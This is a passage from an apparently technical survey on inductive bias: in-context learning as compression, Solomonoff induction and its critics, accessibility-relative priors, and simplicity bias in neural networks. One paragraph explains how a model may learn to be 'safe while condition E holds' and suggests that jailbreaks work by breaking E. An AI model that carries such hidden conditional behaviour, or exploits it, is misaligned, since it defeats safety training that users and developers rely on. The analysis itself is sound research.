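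In a further experiment, the network had to output the coefficients of a polynomial with many more terms than the true function needed, which showed the fitted models directly. Given 15 noisy examples of a line or a cubic, the past-token network used high-degree terms to fit the noise, while the next-token network stayed closer to the true curve. However, all the training tasks in each run were lines or cubics, so the next-token network could have learned from them not to use high-degree terms. Training on tasks with high-degree terms would help separate a general preference for simple curves from one learned in training.

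Elmoznino and colleagues also trained networks on sequences from hidden Markov models, and for some networks they counted only the predictions in the second half of each sequence towards the loss. These networks did worse than the others with short contexts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant beyond 100 items. The early terms of the code length therefore affect how quickly a network learns from its prompt.

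### Small samples, large samples and different architectures

Elmoznino and colleagues next compared in-context learning with ordinary gradient training. For each task, they trained a five-layer network from random starting weights on between 20 and 2,000 examples. In-context learning had lower error on every family of tasks when there were few examples, but the gradient-trained network caught up when there were many, and on Mastermind it overtook the in-context learner.

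The in-context learner had already trained on 10,000 tasks of the same kind, while the gradient-trained network had seen none. The in-context learner's advantage in small samples is therefore good evidence that training on suitable earlier tasks helps, but weaker evidence that compression produced the advantage. Penalising large weights and stopping training early shortened the gradient-trained network's code on linear regression, but the network still did worse than the in-context learner when examples were few.

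Marty and colleagues give a formula for why the size of the sample should matter. For N examples, they write the expected cost of a model, apart from unavoidable noise, as

description length of the model + N × excess log loss per example.

Suppose a rough rule takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.3 bits per label, while a more accurate one takes 1,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.05. The rough rule gives the shorter total up to 3,600 examples, and the accurate rule does beyond that. As the number of examples grows, the description length becomes a negligible part of the total, which fits the finding that next-token and past-token training end up equal.

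The in-context learner's later failure on Mastermind has a different cause, underfitting. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that it has only a single pass through a fixed number of layers to fit its model, and must hold that model in its activations. Gradient training can continue as long as the error keeps falling, and it stores the result in the weights, which are much more numerous. They suggest giving in-context learners a variable amount of computation, or combining the two methods so that one handles recent examples and the other a large number of older ones.

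The results also depended on the architecture. The experiments included Transformers with and without the 128-number bottleneck, and two versions of Mamba, a *state-space model* that carries a fixed-size summary from one item to the next. On Mastermind, only the Transformer without the bottleneck did well. On sequences from hidden Markov models, the Mamba models did better than that Transformer. All four models minimised the same loss on the same tasks, so the objective alone does not determine how short the code becomes.

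### GPT-4 on Mastermind, and later models

In their last experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues tested a large language model on Mastermind. They call it GPT-4, but an appendix identifies it as GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The prompt explained the rules and listed guesses with their labels, and the model had to give the label of a new guess. Its log loss was much higher than that of the small network trained on Mastermind, and also higher than that of a baseline that ignored the guess and gave each label a probability equal to its frequency in the prompt.

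Broad pre-training had therefore not produced a learner that could encode this task's labels in few bits. But the test required an immediate two-digit answer, so the model could not work through the possibilities in writing. Log loss also penalises overconfidence. A forecaster that puts 99% on one of the 81 possible labels, spreads the rest evenly, and is right 40% of the time loses about 7.8 bits per label, while one that gives every label the same probability loses 6.3. So the poor score could reflect poorly calibrated probabilities as well as bad inference.

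Later results on the board game suggest that written reasoning makes a large difference. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2025), in *MastermindEval*, gave models the record of a game in which only one code was still possible and asked for that code. With four positions and six symbols, GPT-4o found the code in 3% of games, while o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, found it in 99%. When the models chose their own guesses, GPT-4o solved 33% of games and o3-mini solved 86%. Longer codes were still difficult for o3-mini, which solved 29% of games with seven positions and nine symbols. These games test deduction from known rules, and a model can succeed at that without forecasting labels well.

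*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on less familiar material. Experts wrote 500 long contexts with information that models could not have learned in pre-training, such as the laws of an invented country or the results of an experiment. Without the context, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% in the category that included finding laws in experimental data and reasoning about simulated environments. Models often ignored parts of the context or failed to follow instructions, so the low scores don't measure induction alone.

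Two other studies test some of these skills separately. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that openly available models can form an internal representation of a structure from their prompt but fail to use it in a later task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better, particularly when the hidden structure was a simple line. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models had to discover a hidden rule by proposing tests. GPT-5.2-Chat needed an average of 5.6 turns per game, compared with 8 to 11 for most models. Llama 4 Maverick was among the models most inclined to propose tests that fitted their current hypothesis, and it relied on repeated guesses.

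None of these studies measures code length, so they neither repeat nor overturn the GPT-4o result. Newer models clearly reason better about Mastermind than GPT-4o did, but learning unfamiliar material from a prompt was still hard for leading models in early 2026. Repeating the original experiment could show whether they now assign good probabilities to the labels of an unfamiliar task.

### Adding the model's length to the objective

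Next-token loss has no term for the learner's complexity, so one remedy is to add such a term. Elmoznino and colleagues mention the possibility of minimising the learner's Kolmogorov complexity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) describe a suitable objective for Transformers that classify sequences. They study ordinary training on one dataset, without in-context learning, but the difficulty of measuring a network's complexity is the same in both settings.

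Their starting point is the two-part code. For a network with weights h and a prior α over possible weights, the total is

−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, h).

The second term is the usual training loss. The first depends entirely on the prior, so choosing α amounts to choosing the inductive bias. Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code *universal* if its shortest description of any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. This requires a model that can compute anything a computer can, and a prior that gives every function a description about as short as its shortest program.

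A real Transformer cannot meet the first condition, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. Shaw and colleagues therefore prove their result for a series of ever larger Transformers. They use a compiler to build weights that make each network imitate a general-purpose computer. Learned tokens in front of the input hold the computer's program. More layers allow the program to run for longer, and a longer context gives it more memory. A prior can then assign a code length of |z| bits to a network that runs program z, where |z| is the program's length in bits. As the networks grow, the shortest total code length comes within a constant of the universal code's.

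The constant limits what the theorem implies about any actual dataset. It does not depend on the data, but it depends on the rival code and may be thousands of bits. The three labels on the 19-hour clock take only 12.7 bits uncompressed, so a guarantee with such a constant could not favour x over x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). Shaw and colleagues state that their guarantees do not ensure good performance with finite models and data. The guarantees also concern the lowest value of the objective, which training may not find.

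To test this last point, Shaw and colleagues needed an objective that gradient descent could optimise, so they chose a variational code, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of an exact value. The code length of the weights is the KL divergence from the prior to these distributions, which is low for weights that need little precision. The prior is a mixture of bell curves shared by groups of weights, so the total code length falls when many weights cluster around a few values. They prove that this objective also comes within a constant of the ideal as the networks grow.

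The test task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The rule is short, but Transformers trained in the ordinary way often fail on strings longer than those in the training data. Shaw and colleagues also used their compiler to construct a network that computes parity correctly, for comparison with networks produced by training. All three networks in the table classified every training string correctly.

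| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of weights (bits) | Cost of training labels (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Training loss only | Not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Constructed by the compiler | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the network that generalises, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter than that of the network that training found from random weights. Standard optimisers did not come close to finding the shorter solution. The problem appeared again in a much smaller network that only had to copy its input. Its shared prior had collapsed into a single peak, while the solution constructed by hand used several narrow peaks. Blier and Ollivier had a similar difficulty in 2018. Their variational codes were longer than prequential codes, even though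 they had trained the networks specifically to make the variational codes short.

The experiment tests only one task, parity, which suits an objective based on short programs, so it is weak support for a general conclusion. But it does show that an objective can rank solutions correctly without helping training find the best one. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for optimisation methods that prevent the prior from collapsing, or for other objectives with the same guarantee.

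## Preferring short programs as a universal assumption

Shaw and colleagues' objective needs a prior over networks, and their theoretical version gives more weight to networks that run short programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind for predictors in general in 1964. His method, *Solomonoff induction*, averages the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Some advocates think it solves the problem of induction, because no program can ever beat it by more than a fixed number of bits. Critics object that which programs are shorter depends on the programming language, and that no computer can run the method.

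### A mixture of all programs

Suppose we have a list of predictors, called experts. Expert i gives a sequence x the probability νᵢ(x) and has an initial weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture of the experts is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

As with the mixture of coins, ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every expert, which gives the regret bound:

log loss of ξ on x − log loss of νᵢ on x ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

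The bound holds for every sequence, even one that an opponent has picked to make the mixture fail.

Solomonoff induction uses all programs as experts. It can weight each n-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1. The *universal prior* M(x) is the probability that the output of a program written this way begins with x. Because some programs stop producing output, the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1.

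A predictor with a 20-bit program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in the mixture, about one in a million, so the mixture's total loss can exceed the predictor's by at most 20 bits. That is 0.00002 bits per symbol over a million symbols, but 2 bits per example over ten yes/no examples in a prompt. Guessing with 50/50 odds loses only 1 bit per example, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for such a prompt. Most real programs are much longer than 20 bits, which makes the bound even weaker.

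If the rival assigns probability 1 to every correct symbol, the bound also limits the number of mistakes the mixture can make. The mixture loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) separates two claims that such results can support. A predictor is *reliable* if its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. It is *optimal* if, for each computable predictor, there is a fixed limit on how much that predictor can outperform it, whatever the data. Reliability is useful only if the world is computable, which is a very broad inductive assumption. Optimality requires no assumption about the world, because it only compares the predictor with other computable predictors.

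### A free lunch in classification

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that the limit on mistakes does not restrict when they happen. In classification, the learner receives labels only during training, so it could make all 20 mistakes afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter therefore prove separate results for yes/no labels on a finite set of inputs.

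There is a free lunch under the universal prior. Suppose target functions are drawn from that prior, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, and the learner sees the labels of all but k inputs. If the total number of inputs is large enough, some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2 on the remaining k. When every training label is 1, this algorithm predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it always predicts the same label, whichever has the lower expected error, which is at most 1/2.

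The advantage comes from the function that is 1 everywhere. It has a short program, so its probability stays above a fixed minimum however many inputs there are. Functions that equal 1 on all the training inputs but 0 somewhere among the last k become less probable as the number of inputs grows. If the constant function has a probability of 0.01, the expected error falls to about 0.495. Lattimore and Hutter call this result extremely weak. They add that not every non-uniform distribution gives some algorithms an advantage, because some distributions have symmetries that make all algorithms perform equally well.

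Their stronger result is about a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training labels. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the training set consists of the eight strings that begin with 0, all its labels are 0. The simplest consistent function is then probably 0 everywhere, which is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. If coin tosses decide which inputs go into the training set, the simplest consistent function is very likely the correct one. (With so few inputs, the outcome also depends on the programming language.)

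The proof relies on a random choice of training inputs being incompressible. Suppose a random 1% of a million inputs are in the training set. Wherever the learner's function disagrees with the true one, the input can't have been a training example, and knowing this saves log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits in describing the choice. If there were many errors, the total saving would exceed the bits needed to describe the two functions, and the choice would be compressible after all. If the true function takes 100 bits, the learner's takes no more, since the learner picked the simplest function that fits the training data. Describing both therefore takes at most 200 bits, which limits the errors to 13,800 of the 990,000 other inputs, or 1.4%. The theorem also includes constants, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at 100 to 500 bits each, and two of these raise the limit to between roughly 3% and 8%.

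This guarantee holds only if the target function is simple relative to the number of inputs, the labels are free of noise, and the training inputs are selected at random. The learner must also be able to find the simplest consistent function, which no computer can do in general. Lattimore and Hutter call the bias universal because it favours no kind of structured problem over another. It neglects problems without structure, which are nearly all possible problems, but they consider these no more interesting than predicting coin tosses.

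### Dependence on the programming language

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter present Kolmogorov complexity as the formal and universal measure of simplicity that Occam's razor needs. Their case for universality relies on the *invariance theorem*. Any universal computer can run an interpreter for any other, so the length of an object's shortest program differs between two languages by at most the length of an interpreter.

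This limit is too loose to settle the question of the 19-hour clock. Let U be an ordinary universal computer, and let V be a computer that computes f₂ if a program's first bit is 0 and runs the rest of the program on U if it is 1. V can compute everything that U can, and each of U's programs becomes only one bit longer. But f₂ has a one-bit program on V. If the shortest program for f₁ takes 10 bits on U, it takes 11 on V, so f₂ has 1,024 times the weight of f₁. After the examples at 4, 8 and 11, which fit both functions, a learner based on V predicts 9 at input 0.

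The regret bound gives no reason to reject V, because a learner based on V loses at most one bit more than a learner based on U. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a more general 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter. For sequences of any chosen length, a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way. A universal prior could therefore make any prediction about a ten-example prompt.

Sterkenburg explains how this is compatible with the invariance theorem. The complexities per symbol that two fixed computers assign to a sequence converge as the sequence grows, but if we choose the computers after fixing the sequence, the difference can be as large as we like. The theorem therefore helps with long sequences, while few-shot learning involves short ones.

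Sterkenburg also questions whether the guarantee depends on simplicity at all. Any prior can be recast as a preference for short descriptions in some code. The class of universal priors also stays the same if we generate random programs with a biased coin, or with many other random sources, instead of a fair coin. With a biased coin, a program's weight no longer depends only on its length. All these priors give every computable predictor some positive weight, and this property alone makes the method reliable. He thinks Occam's razor adds nothing to that explanation.

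Some ranking of programs is unavoidable, since infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if all but a few are tiny. But the mathematics does not determine which programs should get the large weights. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the constants are small for natural computers, and that the quirks disappear in their example once there are more than 1,000 inputs. This reply is reasonable for large problems, but it relies on a shared sense of what makes a computer natural.

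### Why no computable predictor is universal

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against any universal method of prediction that a computer could run. Sterkenburg's simple version starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence one symbol at a time, always adding a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor therefore loses at least 1 bit on every symbol. But the procedure that builds the sequence is a program, so another predictor could forecast every symbol correctly.

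The procedure produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on when applied to Laplace's rule, with ties resolved in favour of 0. A mixture of Laplace's rule and an expert that always predicts alternation would quickly learn to predict this sequence. But the mixture is also computable, so the same procedure produces another sequence that it fails to predict.

Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because it is incomputable. No general method can determine which programs will eventually output x, so M(x) cannot be calculated exactly. A computer can estimate M(x) by running more programs for longer, and this estimate never falls. But a forecast is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as the computation continues. The forecasts eventually converge, but there is no general way to tell how close they are to their limit at any given time.

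Anyone who wants a forecast must stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also rejects Solomonoff induction as an ideal for real methods to approximate. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal computer and a time limit under which that predictor counts as an approximation, so the ideal gives no reason to prefer one method over another.

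Sterkenburg reports a 2023 argument by Sven Neth that combines this objection with the one about language. Neth argues that advocates cannot rely on their answers to both objections at once. Their answer to incomputability is that computable approximations exist. Their answer to arbitrariness is that predictors based on different computers converge on the same forecasts in the long run, with probability 1 if a computable process generates the data. But two computable approximations need not converge.

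Ebtekar and colleagues reply that defeating the ideal method takes vastly more computation than approximating it usefully. A simple approximation runs all programs in parallel and spends a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of its time on those that start with any particular n bits. It competes well with every expert that is both short and fast, but runs about a million times slower than a 20-bit expert and 10³⁰ times slower than a 100-bit one. Constructing a sequence that defeats the ideal method requires waiting for even the slowest programs to finish, which takes a time that grows faster than any computable function. Among simple computers with five internal states, the slowest to halt takes 47,176,870 steps. One known six-state machine runs for a number of steps far too large to write out.

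This reply defends the ideal predictor against Putnam's argument, since nobody will ever encounter such a sequence, but it doesn't defend the approximations. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every computable predictor can fall behind another by an unlimited amount, even when both take about the same time to run.

### Conditioning on everything the learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues also accept that no notion of simplicity is absolute. They replace simplicity with *accessibility*, an idea they take from Schurz, who compares a forecaster only with methods it could use. The accessibility of a piece of information depends on the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. One could specify the text of *Hamlet* with the full text, a compressed file, a short download command, or just the title if the recipient knows the play by heart. The length of the shortest instruction therefore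 depends on what the recipient already has, which they call the *information vantage point*.

Formally, the learner is a fixed universal computer with access to a stored string q, which holds everything available before prediction starts, such as software, datasets, web pages and pretrained models. The new prior, Mᵠ(x), is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output that begins with x. A program that runs a huge language model can now be short, because it only needs to specify the model's location in q. Unusual programming languages are also no longer a problem, as long as q contains interpreters for them.

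Ebtekar and colleagues note that, for the 19-hour clock, it is easy to write a predictor that settles on f₁ after one example. No accessible predictor would settle on f₂ before seeing all three examples, because its code would have to contain information equivalent to the missing ones.

Their main theorem makes this precise with a version of mutual information for individual strings. Let p be the code of a rival predictor and x the data. The code length of x is its log loss under the universal prior, so define

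information in p about x = code length of x given q − code length of x given both q and p.

The theorem then states that

log loss of Mᵠ on x − log loss of p on x ≤ information in p about x + a constant.

A learner that has both q and p can run p as one of its options. That option has a fixed weight in the learner's mixture, so the learner's loss exceeds p's by at most a constant. The loss of a learner that has only q is higher than the first learner's by exactly the number of bits that p saves. Adding the two differences gives the bound.

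The usual regret bound depends on the length of the rival's program, which can overstate the rival's advantage. A million random digits in the rival's code make its program very long, but they give it almost no advantage if they are unrelated to x. If the clock function is random and the rival's code contains the function's 16 unseen labels, however, the rival can outperform by about 68 bits, because its code holds that much information about the data.

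A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. If a program r bits long reads q, uses unlimited random numbers, and outputs a predictor, then on average the predictor contains at most roughly r bits of information about x. A lucky guess can exceed this limit, but the chance of exceeding it by 20 bits is at most one in a million.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply this result to engineers as well as to software. They assume that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including an engineer at work. The engineer can give an AI system everything she knows, but she cannot create further information about data she has not seen. They conclude that no predictor anyone could realistically build will do much better than Mᵠ.

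The conclusion depends on what q contains. If q holds only public data, an engineer with private measurements may beat Mᵠ by as many bits as those measurements save. The arrangement of q also matters. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. It contains next year's news, but the directions to the right book would be about as long as the book itself. If a librarian displayed one book at the entrance, the directions to that book would be short. Likewise, Mᵠ would favour f₂ if f₂ had the first address in q. The prior is therefore still not neutral, but it now depends on facts about the learner that we can examine rather than on a free choice of language.

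### Past tasks as background or as data

A learner can put its past experience into q or treat it as the start of the sequence it is predicting. If that sequence has begun with 7,319 zeros, the universal prior gives a 1 very little probability, because no short program would switch to 1 after exactly that many zeros. If the zeros are in q instead and a new sequence begins, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed minimum, however many zeros q contains. Only the loss on the new sequence then counts, so the learner has to allow for "always 1" as well as "always 0".

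The choice affects the limit on the learner's loss over many tasks. With 50 tasks and a rival predictor whose program takes 20 bits, a learner that starts afresh each time can lose up to 20 bits more than the rival on every task, or 1,000 in total. A learner that treats the tasks as one long sequence can lose at most 20 bits more overall. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore prefer the long sequence when the goal is to minimise total loss. But this limit applies only to the total, so the learner could still lose all 20 extra bits on task 51.

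### Whether this answers the meta-level theorem

Ebtekar and colleagues say the only known answer to the meta-level No Free Lunch theorem is rooted in algorithmic information theory. Their own theorem supports this claim in a specific sense, by guaranteeing that no accessible rival will do much better than Mᵠ, whatever the next task is. It does not guarantee that Mᵠ will predict well. If function 51 on the clock is random, every forecaster loses an average of at least 4.25 bits per label, and the theorem still holds. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot be sure the world has any structure.

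Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a bound that does guarantee accuracy, provided a computable process generates the data. The expected total loss of Mᵠ then exceeds the lowest attainable by at most the complexity of that process given q, plus a constant. A process that takes 100 bits to describe given q therefore adds at most about 100 bits to the loss, however long the sequence. They consider this bound less convincing than their main theorem, because a learner's knowledge limits the rivals it could build but not how complicated the world is.

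The main theorem is therefore the same kind of answer as Schurz's meta-induction, with a much larger pool of methods. In Schurz's version, a good method that nobody thought to include could do much better than the forecaster. Here the pool contains every program, and beating the mixture by a wide margin requires information that the learner did not have. This is an improvement, but no computer can run the method. Calling it the "only" answer seems too strong, since meta-induction also guarantees low regret without assumptions about the sequence, and people can use it.

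The guarantee also holds only for log loss, which rewards a forecaster for hedging. If the learner must instead name the next symbol and the loss is the number of mistakes, an opponent can choose a sequence that makes every answer wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right on at least half of that sequence, yet neither contains any real information about the data. Building such a sequence against Mᵠ requires an incomputable procedure, so it is unlikely to arise naturally. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a modified bound would cover this case.

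An example from AI safety shows a limit of the guarantee. Suppose a developer trains a model on safe responses, and a condition E happens to hold throughout training. The data fit the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe while E holds, and dangerous otherwise" equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work by making such a condition fail. A universal prior favours the first rule only to the extent that describing E takes extra bits. If describing E takes 10 extra bits, the first rule is about 1,000 times as probable, and further training examples in which E holds do not change that ratio.

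Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that a preference for low complexity can explain how one method works on many kinds of data, but ask what that complexity is relative to, and why. They answer that it is relative to the learner's vantage point. Sterkenburg would prefer that developers identify the bias of each actual method and ask which problems it suits. The two positions are compatible in practice, because any method that runs on a computer falls short of Mᵠ and has its own, more restrictive bias.

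### Learners with limited time

The accessibility argument treats anything a short program could compute as already known, even if the computation would outlast the universe. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the Transformer architecture would have been inaccessible to a researcher in 1960, but that with unlimited computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered it. On this view, much of the progress in machine learning since 1960 added no information, though it clearly improved prediction.

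*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *epiplexity*, a measure of the structural information that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It excludes *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to such a learner. For example, a generator can turn a 128-bit key into a million digits that pass for random. The digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program and the key reproduce them. But a learner that cannot search through 2¹²⁸ keys can do no better than guess, so for that learner the digits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no structure to learn.

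Finzi and colleagues use the measure to address three apparent paradoxes. In standard theory, a deterministic transformation cannot add information, the order of the data does not change how much information they contain, and fitting a model by likelihood can only reproduce the distribution of the data. Multiplication illustrates the first two. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so factoring it adds no information in the standard sense. But multiplying is quick and factoring is slow, so a learner with limited time gains a lot from being told the factors, and it matters whether it sees the primes or the product first.

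The theorem that no short program can create information holds only when computation is unlimited, as these cases also show. For real systems, generating or rearranging data can add useful information. Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates of epiplexity track performance on later tasks and help identify changes to training data that improve out-of-distribution generalisation. They present the measure as a guide to choosing data, whereas most theory in this area is about choosing models.

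*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for learners with limited time. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input, predicts a yes/no label, and then sees the correct label. The inputs can depend on one another in any way. One function, chosen from a known class of VC dimension d before the inputs are drawn, determines all the labels.

Without further help, even very simple classes can be impossible to learn in this setting. Suppose the label says whether a number lies above an unknown cutoff. An opponent can keep choosing numbers from the range where the cutoff might still be, and the learner may be wrong every time. Voitovych and colleagues therefore give the learner a *simulator*, a program that generates sequences of inputs much like the real ones. If D is the KL divergence from the real process to the simulator and N is the number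 of simulated sequences, then the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

d log T + dT/N + dD + DT / log(1 + N/T).

With a perfect simulator, D is zero. For 100,000 rounds, 100,000 simulated sequences and d = 10, the bound is about 180 mistakes, up to a constant factor. So the VC dimension controls the number of mistakes, as it does when examples are independent.

An imperfect simulator is much less useful. If D = 1, reducing the last term to a tenth of the rounds takes about 1,000 simulated sequences per round, and reducing it to a hundredth takes about 10³⁰. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable if the simulator can only generate whole sequences. If the labels may come from a function outside the class, such a simulator is not enough, even for some classes with VC dimension 1.

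A simulator that can continue any given beginning avoids both problems. The regret is then of the order of √(dT(1 + D)), even if no function in the class fits the labels perfectly. For d = 10, D = 1 and 100,000 rounds, this is about 1,400 more mistakes than the best function in the class makes. The algorithm runs in a reasonable time if it can call a procedure that finds the function in the class with the fewest errors on given data. Voitovych and colleagues cite language models, which generate text by continuing a beginning, as part of their motivation.

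For their version of universal induction, Voitovych and colleagues replace the specific simulator with a universal one. It covers every process that a computer could simulate within some fixed polynomial time limit, much as the universal prior covers every program. One algorithm can then learn from inputs that nature produces by any of these processes, without knowing which, and the fraction of rounds on which it makes a mistake tends to zero. The rate depends on d and on the process's *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that simulates it within the time limit.

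Unlike Solomonoff induction, this algorithm is computable, but its guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Suppose the divergence from the real process to the universal simulator is 20 bits, and the learner simulates T² sequences, where T is the number of rounds. If we ignore constant factors, the last term of the bound is 20T/log₂ T. This exceeds T until T reaches about a million, and falls to a tenth of T only after about 10⁶⁰ rounds. It would help if the learner could simulate continuations of a given beginning, but under standard assumptions in cryptography, this can't be done efficiently with the universal simulator. Voitovych and colleagues show that it can be done efficiently for narrower families, such as systems in which each state is a linear function of the previous one plus noise.

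The theorem removes the assumption that inputs are independent, but it still needs a suitable class of labelling functions. On the 19-hour clock, the simulator would help predict which inputs come next, but someone would still have to specify straight lines as the class of labelling functions.

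## Whether neural networks favour simple functions before and after training

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but trainable neural networks may share some of its preference for short programs. Any such preference must come from the functions that a network's random starting weights make probable, the functions that training then finds, or both. The ability to approximate nearly any function does not explain it, because histograms have the same ability, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out.

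### How random weights can favour simple functions

For a single artificial neuron with few possible settings, we can count how many settings compute each function. Suppose the neuron has two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve always output 0 and four always output 1. The other 11 settings each compute a different function, and no setting computes the remaining three of the 16 possible functions. A random setting therefore computes a constant function 59% of the time, whereas a function picked at random from the 16 is constant only 12.5% of the time.

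Now suppose the training data contain three of the four possible inputs, all with label 0, and omit x₁ = x₂ = 1. Thirteen settings fit: the twelve that always output 0, and one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A random choice among these settings predicts 0 for the missing input with probability 12/13, although only one of the two functions that fit predicts 0. This bias helps if the target is constant and hurts if the target is "both inputs are 1", as the No Free Lunch theorem implies.

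Larger networks show a similar bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, a disproportionate share of weight settings computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Small networks can encode small logic circuits, which are related but not identical to short programs. Nobody has yet shown that the bias extends to all short programs.

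A bias towards simple functions can produce generalisation without gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes *guess-and-check*, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example. Suppose one draw in a million computes the target function. A network that is wrong on at least 5% of inputs has a probability of at most 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion, of fitting 500 independent examples. The first network to fit them all is therefore more than 100,000 times as likely to compute the target as to have an error rate of 5% or more.

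The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the expected number of draws, just as it grows with the logarithm of the size of a finite hypothesis class. If only one draw in 10¹⁰⁰ computed the target, it would take about 4,500 examples for the target to gain the advantage over networks with 5% error, and finding the target by random draws would be infeasible. The argument therefore assumes that random weights are reasonably likely to compute the target, which is an inductive assumption about the target.

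### Compressing the labels of real datasets

Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets for a receiver who already has the inputs. The total compressed size gives an upper bound on the labels' Kolmogorov complexity. It includes the labels encoded with the network's probabilities, the compressed weights, and the code for the architecture and decompressor.

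CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, so sending its labels directly takes 332 kilobits. Goldblum and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which are designed for images, greatly reduced the number of bits needed for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and that simpler networks did the same for most of the tabular datasets they tried. This number includes the bits that describe the network, so memorising random labels could not have produced these savings. The labels in these datasets therefore follow rules simple enough for a network to express in few bits. However, people tend to publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern, so the sample may overstate how common such rules are.

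Goldblum and colleagues then gave convolutional networks tabular data, which did not suit them. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, which makes sense because neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring columns in a table need not be. The researchers turned each row into an image, with one pixel per column and zeros filling the rest. The tasks included predicting clicks and airline delays.

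Goldblum and colleagues related simplicity to test error with the same kind of bound as for choosing among 100 million models. They replaced the logarithm of the number of models with K ln 2, where K is the length of the compressed network in bits. With 100,000 training examples and a 1% chance that the bound fails, test error exceeds training error by at most 5.9 percentage points for a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and 18.6 points for one that compresses to 10,000. On the tabular data, the bound was close to the actual test error. They conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of the networks' success on these data.

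The result shows that a network designed for images can find simple rules in data without spatial structure. But the bound applies to any compressible solution, regardless of what produced it. It therefore cannot show whether the architecture or the training method made the solution simple, or whether a quite different kind of learner would have found an equally simple one.

### Sequence probabilities before and after training

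A language model gives every sequence a probability, which researchers can compare directly with a measure of the sequence's complexity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. They could compute this length because the formula language is restricted enough for them to list all the small formulas.

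The average probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, much as probability does under the universal prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had already been trained on a vast amount of text written by people, who often write down simple sequences, so its bias towards simple sequences could have come entirely from that text.

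To remove this possibility, they tested GPT-2 models with random weights. Each new set of weights generated one sequence of ten binary symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. Only four of the 1,024 sequences have a complexity of 1 or 2, so uniform sampling would rarely produce them. The untrained models generated low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than high-complexity ones, and trained GPT-2 models had an even stronger bias towards low complexity.

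Untrained models could complete sequences better than chance when the full sequence had low complexity. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, since the models' average accuracy over all 1,024 sequences must still be 1/2.

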